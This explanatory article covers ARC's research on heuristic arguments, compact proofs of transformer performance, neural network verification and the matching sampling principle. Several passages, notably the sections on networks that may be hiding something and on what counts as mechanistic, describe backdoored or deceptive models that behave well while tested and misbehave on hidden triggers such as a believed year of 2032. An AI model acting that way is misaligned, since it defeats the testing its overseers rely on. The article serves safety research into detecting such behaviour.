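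Number theorists use a much better tool, the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n. But it applies only to primes, people have to judge which questions it suits, and it leaves out the factor of 1.32 when estimating the number of twin primes. Adding known facts about the primes would correct that estimate, but it would also let people reach any conclusion they liked by choosing which facts to add.

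Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, has a different weakness. It learns from experience which predictions come true, so the twin prime argument wouldn't change its estimate until many other heuristic arguments had worked.

The most developed candidate in the 2022 paper tracks averages and the ways quantities vary together, and sets whatever it isn't tracking to zero. (ARC's layer-by-layer method for networks grew out of this idea.) It meets every requirement except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together, are 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to 0. The estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

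1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

which is impossible, because a square is never negative.

A good repair for this case is to assume that if X and Z both follow Y closely, they also follow each other. The natural guess for their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. But the same contradiction arises with relationships among six variables at once, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for that case that avoided an exponential increase in computing time. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would be quick, but it would discard the information behind the estimate, and a simple version would violate linearity.

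Neyman later found an estimator for logic circuits that does satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs. It turns the two requirements into a long list of constraints and uses a standard optimization method to find numbers that fit them. But arguments containing no useful information could change its estimates. Linearity and respect for proofs evidently allow some very strange estimators, so ARC looked for another requirement that would exclude them.

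### Errors that nobody can predict

The requirement ARC tried comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. Suppose someone will soon learn more about Y and revise an estimate of it. The law requires the average of the revised estimate, judged by what the person knows now, to equal the current estimate:

E[E[Y | more information] | less information] = E[Y | less information].

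In the sum of digits, the estimate is 90 before anyone works out the digit for √101. Afterwards it will be 85.5 plus that digit, which gives ten possible estimates from 85.5 to 94.5, with an average of 90. If the average were 92, then 92 would have been the better estimate before the digit was known.

Christiano and colleagues turn this into a condition on heuristic estimators, which they call iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set, then

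G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A companion condition, error orthogonality, rules out errors that follow a pattern. For example, if an estimator's figure for a network's failure rate tended to be too low whenever its estimate of some internal value was high, a user could improve the figure by adding a suitable multiple of that estimate. The estimator would not be using all the information available to it. This condition matters a great deal for very rare failures, because nobody can run enough tests to discover that the estimates are consistently too low.

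Both conditions are hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, by checking whether the quantity is one of its own later estimates and returning the current one if it is. The conditions also offer little guidance on how to build an estimator, because even the simplest quantity they apply to contains the estimator's own program.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the estimator's guess about its own errors with an ordinary average over many similar problems. An estimate f is "accurate" with respect to another quantity X if

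E[(Y − f) × X] = 0,

where the average runs over some chosen distribution of problems. They prove that this holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce the average squared error. Linear regression, the standard way to find the best weighted combination of several estimates, always has this property. But to find the weights, a program has to know how strongly the estimates correlate with each other.

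They tested the idea on a problem that sounds easy, the average product of n correlated bell-curve variables. An old theorem turns the answer into a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables give three terms:

Cov(1,2)Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)Cov(2,3).

With 40 variables there are about 3 × 10²³ terms. An argument can pick out a huge but well-organized subset of the terms and add them up quickly. Combining two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many terms they share, and the paper's main negative result is that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do this. The proof builds one subset from a puzzle's possible answers and the other from the ways to satisfy its rules, so the shared terms are exactly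 the solutions.

This rules out only an exact weighted combination, although the paper conjectures that no other exact method is efficient. The paper also proves that an algorithm can find an approximately accurate combination by sampling terms from one argument and checking how many appear in the other. The algorithm is efficient as long as the arguments don't overlap too much. If two enormous subsets differ by a single term, its running time can become exponential.

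Their other test was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for all such choices. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Different presumptions of independence give different estimates:

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From row sums | ½ × 3 × 7 | 10.5 |
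| From column sums | ½ × 4 × 6 | 12 |
| From the total | ⅛ × 10² | 12.5 |
| Rows × columns ÷ total | 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 | 10.08 |

The estimate in the last line fails the accuracy test, although it is a natural way to combine the other estimates. It starts from the total, then corrects for the requirement that the entries come from different rows and columns, and it is never negative for a table without negative entries. Regression passes the test but gives worse answers in some obvious cases. For example, a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros has permanent 0, but regression gives a negative number.

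A test is probably wrong if it rejects the sensible combination and accepts the other. The authors objected most to the fact that accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice of similar problems to average over, while they wanted a best guess about one particular quantity. They stopped using accuracy as the test and left open how to state the principle. According to ARC, most of the work dated from 2023.

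### A universal theory or tested assumptions

Meanwhile, ARC had made heuristic arguments central to its plans for AI safety. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents the plans as a diagram in which solving one problem helps to solve the next. The diagram starts at the bottom with heuristic explanations, which are heuristic arguments about why a network behaves as it does. They are supposed to help researchers estimate rare failures and distinguish different internal causes of the same behavior, which would in turn help with alignment.

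A commenter on the overview challenged the bottom of the diagram. They thought ARC's work on independence was useful, but saw no good evidence that a general theory of it would explain neural networks. The commenter compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs called cellular automata. Such programs can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the foundation of physics.

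The commenter wanted ARC to start from particular networks and test particular assumptions. For instance, ARC had not proposed which features of the fur a theory should treat as independent noise when an image model draws a cat. In the commenter's view, physics had advanced by finding assumptions that hold for a broad class of real systems and still hold when those systems change slightly. A theory meant to cover every possible network gives up that advantage. The results on combining estimates lend this some support, since even a simple product of random variables became intractable when full generality was required.

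ARC's reply called this probably the best critique of its agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began, and conceded part of it. Its author was comfortable defending the broadest version of the program, but thought the narrowest was probably too specific and that ARC had spent too much effort on it. The reply still defended looking for mathematical explanations rather than the stories people tell about a network's parts, and argued that research based on such stories had done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. The commenter thought this standard was too harsh for a young science, because it would have denied Darwin any credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops.

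ARC has since moved somewhat toward the commenter's position. The matching sampling principle gives its newer problems a clear test, and ARC now has fairly general methods that pass it for averages of random products. But these are still mathematical problems that ARC chose, and the commenter had asked for assumptions that come from studying trained networks.

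## How these estimates differ from proofs and from explanations people can read

Some researchers start from particular trained networks. In mechanistic interpretability, they work out what a network's parts do and describe it in words. In formal verification, they prove mathematical statements about the network's behavior. ARC's heuristic explanations borrow from both fields.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees |
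|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The weights, an exact claim and a proof of it | A bound on the network's behavior | The claim holds for every input it covers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The weights and experiments on the network | An account in words of what the parts do | Nothing by itself |
| Heuristic explanation | The weights, a quantity to estimate and a formal description of structure | A best guess of the quantity | Nothing, and new findings can change the guess |

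In practice, the approaches differ most in how they treat the parts of a network that nobody has explained. An interpretability researcher typically removes those parts and checks whether the network still works. A proof has to account for the worst effect those parts could have. A heuristic explanation treats them as random.

### A network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues received funding from ARC for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which they tried to turn an explanation of how a model works into a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single layer, which gives each number an attention score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the four numbers in those proportions.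 On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of all possible lists.

In words, the model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The weights are consistent with this, since raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one list in 10,000. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention score that depends on position, accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

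From the account, a reader can even infer where the model might fail. If a list contains three 62s and one 63, the 63 gets only about 53 percent of the attention. But a reader can't work out the model's accuracy from the account, because "It attends to the largest number and copies it" would be just as good a description of a model that was right 95 percent of the time.

### Turning the account into a proof

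Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. The other is a written argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. The shortest does nothing and concludes that the accuracy is at least 0 percent, which is also valid. Someone who knows nothing about the model can only trade one for the other, since checking half of the lists proves an accuracy of at most 50 percent. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies to see whether understanding the model would give a better trade. These are the average results for four of them:

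| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem that this kind of model is right on a list if it is right on every one of a set of simpler lists. Each simpler list keeps the original's largest number and last number, and fills the other places with copies of the largest and at most one other number from the original. That leaves a few hundred thousand cases to check. The bound falls below the true accuracy because the proof assumes the worst order for each list and counts a list as wrong if the model fails on any of its simpler lists.

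The reduction in computation grows quickly as the lists get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on other versions of the task, with lists of up to 20 numbers. Checking every list of 20 would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The researchers used the second strategy to prove an average accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

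Shorter proofs needed a more detailed understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations. Jason Gross told Daniel Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that the project started as an attempt to get proofs and gradually became a way to measure how good an interpretation is.

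The bounds get looser because a short proof has to assume that every unit reaches its worst case at the same time. For example, the two-input network from the first section outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). If each input can be anything from −1 to 1, each internal unit can reach 2, so adding the two limits proves that the output never exceeds 4. The true maximum is 2, because x₂ can't be high for one unit and low for the other. Treating positive and negative x₂ as separate cases lowers the provable limit to 3, and halving each case again lowers it to 2.5, but each split doubles the number of cases.

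In the largest-number models, small leftovers in the weights that have no apparent pattern weaken the proofs. Calculating an attention score involves multiplying several matrices, and each contains some of this noise. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2024), the leftover part of the product has a spread of about 1.8 when calculated in full. Bounding it one multiplication at a time, without doing the full calculation, gives about 97. A proof that allows for that much noise shows almost nothing about the model's accuracy, even though the actual noise doesn't harm the model.

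### How large a network proofs can reach

Most programs that verify neural networks work like the proof about the two-input network. They pass limits through the layers and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. An annual competition compares these programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 programs and 30 sets, with 3,618 individual problems. AI is already speeding up the work. Researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to create the second-place program with Anthropic's Claude Code.

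The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights. The competing programs tried to determine whether the classifier gives the same answer when somebody slightly changes one pixel, several pixels or all 150,528 values in an image. The programs don't always finish. In tests on 60,000 problems about smaller image classifiers, the eventual winner reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994, even though the networks' designers had trained them so that their robustness could be proved.

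Transformers are harder to verify. For the two image transformers in the competition, the designers used fewer and simpler layers to make verification feasible. These models had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while the largest chatbots have trillions.

Most of these proofs also cover far less than ARC wants to know, typically only small changes to one particular input. The largest-number proofs, by contrast, cover every list the model could receive. In early 2025, Gross's group was trying to extend its approach to small language models. Gross thought the resulting bounds would almost certainly be useless as guarantees, but he hoped to learn from where the proofs lost precision.

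Even a complete proof covers only what someone has stated exactly. One set of competition problems concerns whether a system recognizes questions such as "are you a robot?" when people reword them. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only a small classifier that reads the list. If a rewording produces numbers outside the range the proof covers, the guarantee doesn't apply. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports work on verification but argues that many papers greatly overstate what it achieves.

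### Estimating the noise instead of bounding it

ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. The main reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, if the digits of π are treated as random, a tenth of them should be zeros, but mathematicians had long been unable to prove this. A proof about a network faces the same difficulty with every bit of noise in the weights. ARC prefers to presume that the noise is random.

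Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a model that picks the largest of ten numbers. The method considers each possible answer separately. Suppose the largest number is 50. Wu uses the weights to calculate how the attention scores of the 50 and of the other numbers would be distributed, and stores each distribution as ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. Wu then treats the scores as independent and combines them to estimate how much attention the 50 gets. Similar steps give the distribution of the model's final scores and the average probability it puts on 50. Wu averages the results for all possible answers, weighted by how often each is the largest, to get the estimate for the whole model.

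Wu treats how much attention a number gets and what the model copies from it as unrelated, although the number's size affects both. Even so, Wu's estimate of the average probability on the right answer was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. The best short proof for ten numbers guaranteed only 91.4 percent accuracy on average, for models that were right about 99.9 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because Wu measured probability rather than accuracy and left out lists with repeated numbers.

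The method did worse when Wu added random noise to all of the model's weights. Across 100 models damaged this way, the estimate was on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. That error is modest for an estimate that takes three seconds, but overestimates are dangerous because they make a model look better than it is. A proved lower bound can't do this, although it can be far too pessimistic.

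### Surprise accounting

A proof can be judged by its length and the tightness of its bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposed a single score, measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. The score adds two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behavior once the explanation is given.

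The explanation's own surprise counts the things about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. Without that part of the score, anyone could explain any behavior by listing every case.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. An OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one of its inputs is TRUE, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same inputs and feed into a final OR gate. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

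| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

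The pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits to describe, one for each pair of matching connections. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75 to about 78 percent. This reduces the surprise by barely more than the 15 bits added. Describing how the seven pairs of AND and OR gates match takes only 7 more bits, and it shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

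This last explanation is a proof, but a good heuristic explanation doesn't have to be. ARC's test is whether the total matches the amount of selection, by a designer or by training, that produced the behavior. If it does, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The count depends on which alternatives someone considers. With four possible kinds of gate instead of two, noticing the OR would have counted as 2 bits.

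ARC has since applied the test to a trained network with 10 parameters, which picks out the second-largest of two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's *AlgZoo* puts the total at around 40 bits, more than half of it for two near-coincidences in the weights. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection done by training, so it counts the network as fully understood. ARC has also worked out what several units do in a network with 432 parameters, but doesn't count that as a full explanation because it can't yet use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. Many interpretability researchers would accept much less, but ARC doesn't require that a person be able to read the explanation.

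Wu never did the full count for the largest-number model but strongly suspected that the explanation would use too many bits. An explanation that fails ARC's test can therefore still produce an accurate estimate.

### Networks that may be hiding something

The main objection is that an estimate without a guarantee offers little protection against an adversary. Treating unexplained weights as random is reasonable if they are leftovers from training, but not if someone has planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior) or if training has produced a deceptive model. Filan raised this problem in the interview with Gross and suggested calculating a random sample of the entries in a matrix product instead of assuming that the entries are random. Gross thought this might work but hadn't figured out the details. A random sample could also miss a backdoor that depends on a few unusual entries.

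Interpretability has the same weakness. Researchers have traced how a unit that detects simple curves in an image feeds into another that detects more complete ones. To guarantee that the second unit responds to curves, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. They usually assume there isn't one because nobody has found one. ARC regards this as a reasonable informal heuristic explanation, but it would fail if an adversary had put an anti-curve detector where nobody had looked.

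ARC responds that its conclusions are always open to revision, and that it hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. It also expects to have to build the explanation while the network is training. The explanation could then account for how training shaped the weights, including any backdoor that formed. Someone who received only the finished network would have to find the backdoor from scratch.

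This reply is sensible, but it relies on a good enough search in place of the missing guarantee, and ARC has only early ideas about how to define "good enough". Until ARC has a definition, a low estimated probability of catastrophe could mean either that the network is safe or that the search missed something.

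## The matching sampling principle

An explanation passes ARC's current test if an algorithm can use it to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would in the same computing time. This test is more practical than counting bits of surprise. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every network has an explanation that passes.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave a broader version of the conjecture, that if random sampling can estimate a mathematical quantity, some "mechanistic" algorithm should be able to estimate it just as well. Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm works from the structure of what it is estimating and doesn't assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Hilton added that someone may first have to point out the structure, for example by describing a hidden backdoor.

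Hilton also said ARC prefers this test because it is easier to justify. The group had made some progress with surprise accounting, but it was never clear why an explanation had to meet that standard. An explanation that can't help anyone estimate what a network will do, however, has no obvious use.

### The formal statement

Let M be an architecture, meaning a network's layout without its weights, and let θ be one setting of the weights. Then M_θ(x) is the network's output on an input x, a string of n random bits. When the goal is to estimate a catastrophe probability, M_θ is the model and the catastrophe detector combined into a single network that outputs 1 or 0.

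Chatbots don't receive random bits in practice, but a generator can turn random bits into realistic inputs. In ARC's example, an image generator is connected to a program that classifies pictures of animals. Together they form one larger network that takes random noise as input and outputs a classification.

ARC's first attempt at the conjecture goes like this:

- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that,
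- for every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, the estimate G(θ, π, ε) meets three conditions:
  - **Time:** G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
  - **Error:** the squared error is at most ε² × Var[M_θ(x)], where Var is the variance of the output.
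  - **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The time and error limits come from sampling. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/N, so with 1/ε² samples it is ε² × Var. If ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and G may run for about as long as those runs would take. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4, and G's estimate may be off by at most 0.005.

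The order of the clauses matters. The estimator has to be chosen for the whole architecture before any weights are seen, so it can't contain special knowledge of one network. The explanation can depend on the weights but not on the tolerance, so the same explanation has to work for a rough estimate that takes a second and a precise one that takes a month.

ARC limits the explanation's length partly because it hopes to learn the explanation while the network trains, and wants each update of the explanation to be about as quick as an update of the weights. It also thinks that any object's structure should fit in a description about as long as the object. ARC would call it an "outrageous coincidence" if a network had far more structure than that, without repetition. The limit still allows an explanation with a trillion numbers for a model with a trillion weights.

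### Stopping the explanation from giving the answer

This version has a loophole. The explanation could be a single number, the network's true average output, and the estimator could print it. The explanation would be short and the estimate quick and exact, but nobody would have learned anything about how the network works.

ARC closes the loophole by requiring estimates of many averages instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the usual random input x. After the explanation is fixed, a context is picked at random, and the estimator has to estimate the network's average output over x in that context. For a chatbot, c might specify the user's instructions and x everything else in the conversation.

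If a context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them. No explanation of permitted length could list an answer for each, so it has to contain something that helps with contexts nobody has considered. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x in a given context. The rest of the statement stays the same. ARC calls this a version it is willing to stand behind.

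The new condition limits the average error over contexts, so the estimator can be badly wrong in a few of them. ARC considers accuracy in every context too strict a requirement, because a context could contain a complete computer program for the network to run. Since the explanation can't depend on the context, the estimator would have to analyze any such program, however deviously written, without an explanation of it.

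This concession matters for safety because an error that occurs in only one context in a trillion adds almost nothing to the average, yet that context could be the one in which a deceptive model misbehaves. A developer could make a separate estimate for a particular context, with its own explanation, but only if they already suspected that context.

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a simpler, average-case version of the principle. For any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on average over random weights. This is the special case in which the weights themselves are the random context, leaving nothing for an explanation to describe. ARC's results on random networks concern this case.

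### What counts as mechanistic

Sampling meets the time and error conditions, so without the word "mechanistic" the conjecture would be true but uninteresting. ARC has no clear definition of the word, and Winer warns readers that they won't fully understand the term after reading his account.

His working rule is never to assume that the input-output behavior one hasn't seen looks like the behavior one has seen, for any object. He lists four inferences that the rule forbids:

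- A model had a low loss on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- A unit in layer 6 and a unit in layer 8 were correlated on 100 sampled inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- The same two units were correlated on 100 samples drawn from a calculated description of layer 4, so they are correlated in general.
- Someone used legitimate methods to derive some enormously complicated object from the model, then tried it on 100 samples, so the sample average is the object's true average.

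The last two are meant to stop people from analyzing a network for a step or two and then going back to sampling. By this rule, the quadratic logit decomposition from 2024 would not be mechanistic, because it relied on the assumption that internal numbers recorded on sampled inputs were representative.

ARC has an example that shows how strict the rule is. Suppose that a crude heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0 and says nothing else about it. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts 1 for each of the inputs it has checked and still counts 0 for all the others, so its estimate is

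(100 × 1 + (2ⁿ − 100) × 0)/2ⁿ = 100/2ⁿ.

If the inputs are 100 bits long, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. Almost anyone who saw a hundred 1s in a row would bet that the next output is also 1, and ARC doesn't dispute that the bet would be reasonable. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator that receives the explanation can return 1. Until then, the estimator uses the hundred outputs as evidence only about the inputs that produced them.

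This seemingly perverse rule makes sense once one considers a deceptive model. Hilton says sampling assumes that whatever made the output large on one input is probably present on other inputs too, even though nobody has identified it. But if a model gives a hundred good answers because it can tell it is being tested, that reason is absent after release. The rule requires people to find the reason before they generalize from it. It applies to a model's components as well as to the whole model, so a misleading component gets no more trust than a misleading model.

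ARC suggests recognizing mechanistic algorithms by checking whether they avoid random sampling, but admits that this shortcut isn't entirely correct. A mechanistic algorithm can choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't then treat them as typical. If the 100 inputs in the example had been chosen at random, the mechanistic estimate would still be 100/2ⁿ. Conversely, running the network on evenly spaced inputs and averaging the results involves no randomness but breaks Winer's rule.

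Winer also thinks of mechanistic methods as breaking a large, frightening model into pieces that can't deceive anyone. The pieces have to be both simple and independent of each other. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, but it would be a terrible idea to declare a model safe after checking it one neuron at a time, because deception depends on how the neurons interact.

Winer uses "independence" in a subjective sense, based on the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The trillionth digit of π is either even or odd, but a gambler who can't calculate it would put the chance of an even digit at 50 percent. The same gambler might give a political party a 52 percent chance of winning the next election and see no connection between the digit and the election. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that are uncorrelated in this sense.

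According to Hilton, ARC now has "very few edge cases", and its researchers can usually say with confidence whether an algorithm counts. But they can't yet write a definition that others could use to check their judgments.

### Counting prime factors

Winer's main example, from number theory, is the problem of finding what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

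The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Among the numbers from 1 to 16, it is +1 eight times and −1 eight times (1 counts as even because it has zero prime factors). Let S be the average of λ(i) over all the numbers up to 2³⁰. The fraction of these numbers with an even number of prime factors is (1 + S)/2.

To estimate S by sampling, pick m numbers at random, work out λ for each, and average the results:

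sampling estimate = (1/m) × the sum of λ over the numbers checked.

A mechanistic estimator could start by presuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. The first estimate of S is therefore 0. Each number it checks replaces a presumed 0 with a known +1 or −1, and leaves the guesses about all the other numbers alone:

mechanistic estimate = (1/2³⁰) × the sum of λ over the numbers checked.

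The two formulas differ only in the factor at the front. Suppose m is 10,000 and 5,100 of the numbers checked have an even number of prime factors. The sampling estimate of the fraction is then 51 percent, while the mechanistic estimate is about 50.00001 percent.

If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling. The true S would typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, while a sample of 10,000 has a typical error of 0.01, about 300 times as large. But if 60 percent of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would soon reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay close to 50 percent until it had checked a large share of the billion numbers. Winer says that this sort of estimator could perform terribly. ARC claims that if the presumption of independence fails, some heuristic argument explains the failure, and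 that adding this argument as advice would repair the estimate.

One known piece of advice is that doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i) and the two values cancel. An estimator can use this by grouping each odd number with its repeated doubles (3, 6, 12, 24 and so on up to 2³⁰). A group adds up to zero if it has an even number of members, and otherwise to λ of its smallest member. The estimator can therefore get the exact answer by checking the smallest member of each odd-sized group, which is about 358 million odd numbers, or a third of all the numbers up to 2³⁰.

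### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

When Winer published this example in June 2026, he noted that mathematicians had proved only the presumption that λ is +1 about half the time. He wrote that the independence of λ's values was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

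The theorem implies something a bit narrower than Winer's wording suggests. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for any δ > 0, the sum of λ(i) over all the numbers up to N has size at most some constant times N^(1/2 + δ). Coin flips would give a sum of size about N^(1/2). The sum is therefore hardly ever much larger than independence predicts, but the values aren't independent, as the doubling rule shows. The theorem also doesn't settle by itself whether neighboring values, λ(i) and λ(i + 1), agree half the time.

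For Winer's estimator, the size of the sum is what matters. The starting guess of S = 0 is wrong by exactly the sum divided by N, so there is now a proof that the guess is very good when N is large enough. The theorem doesn't give a figure for 2³⁰ in particular, because it leaves the constant unspecified. (A computer can settle that case by going through all the numbers.)

The proof also weakly supports the matching sampling principle. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, the sum of λ would sometimes have been far larger than the heuristic argument allows, and ARC would have needed to find a reason. The support is weak because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true. The difference in length between the two arguments is more informative. The heuristic argument for S being close to zero takes a sentence or two, while the proof takes 17 million lines, which is roughly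 why ARC doesn't want to wait for proofs about neural networks.

### Why a mechanistic estimate might keep up

Sampling is hard to outperform because random inputs are usually representative, whatever the network computes. ARC uses the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1 to explain why it expects mechanistic estimates to match sampling. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference, because their standard error is 0.005.

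The gap is too large to be chance. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were an independent coin flip, their average would typically be within 0.0000000000000005 of one half. ARC concludes that some structure in the circuit must account for the gap, and it considers two possibilities.

Different gates may reuse the same inputs, as in the earlier circuit with two AND gates. If an explanation lists the shared inputs, the estimator can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

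Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and the circuit might happen to output a 1 for 502 of them, or 49 percent. The explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator uses its computing time to go through the 1,024 cases. The explanation doesn't need to include the 49 percent, because there is no reason for it beyond ordinary chance.

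If there isn't enough time for all 1,024 cases, the estimator checks as many as it can and counts one half for each of the others. These are the typical errors of the two methods for circuits of this kind:

| Inputs checked | Sampling | Using the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

At 512 checks, the explanation only halves the error, its smallest advantage at any budget. ARC expects such small advantages to be common. They arise whenever the budget covers much, but not all, of a network's unexplained randomness. The principle has to cover these cases because it applies to every network, so ARC asks only that an explanation match sampling.

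The group hopes to do much more with trained networks. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may not be able to write a fake 2032 newspaper that would convince it. But suppose three units in the network each respond to a different detail, such as the name of the president, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. An estimator could work out from the weights that this combination is dangerous and estimate its probability, even if nobody had found an input that produced it.

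ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will beat it on trained networks, but the first doesn't imply the second. Sampling itself matches sampling everywhere and never beats it. ARC reasons that a mechanistic estimator can keep up with sampling only by making good use of structure, and that trained networks have plenty of structure. But someone must first find and describe much of that structure. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

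The idea behind all this is what Winer calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a heuristic argument makes a behavior wildly improbable, the behavior has a structural reason. One of his examples is a reversible circuit, which shuffles the possible strings of N bits and never sends two to the same place. Even fairly small random circuits of this type are thought to act like random shuffles, in which case the chance that one leaves every string where it was is 1/(2ᴺ)!, or about one in 3 × 10³⁵ for five bits. Someone who found such a circuit would look for a structural reason, such as pairs of gates that undo each other.

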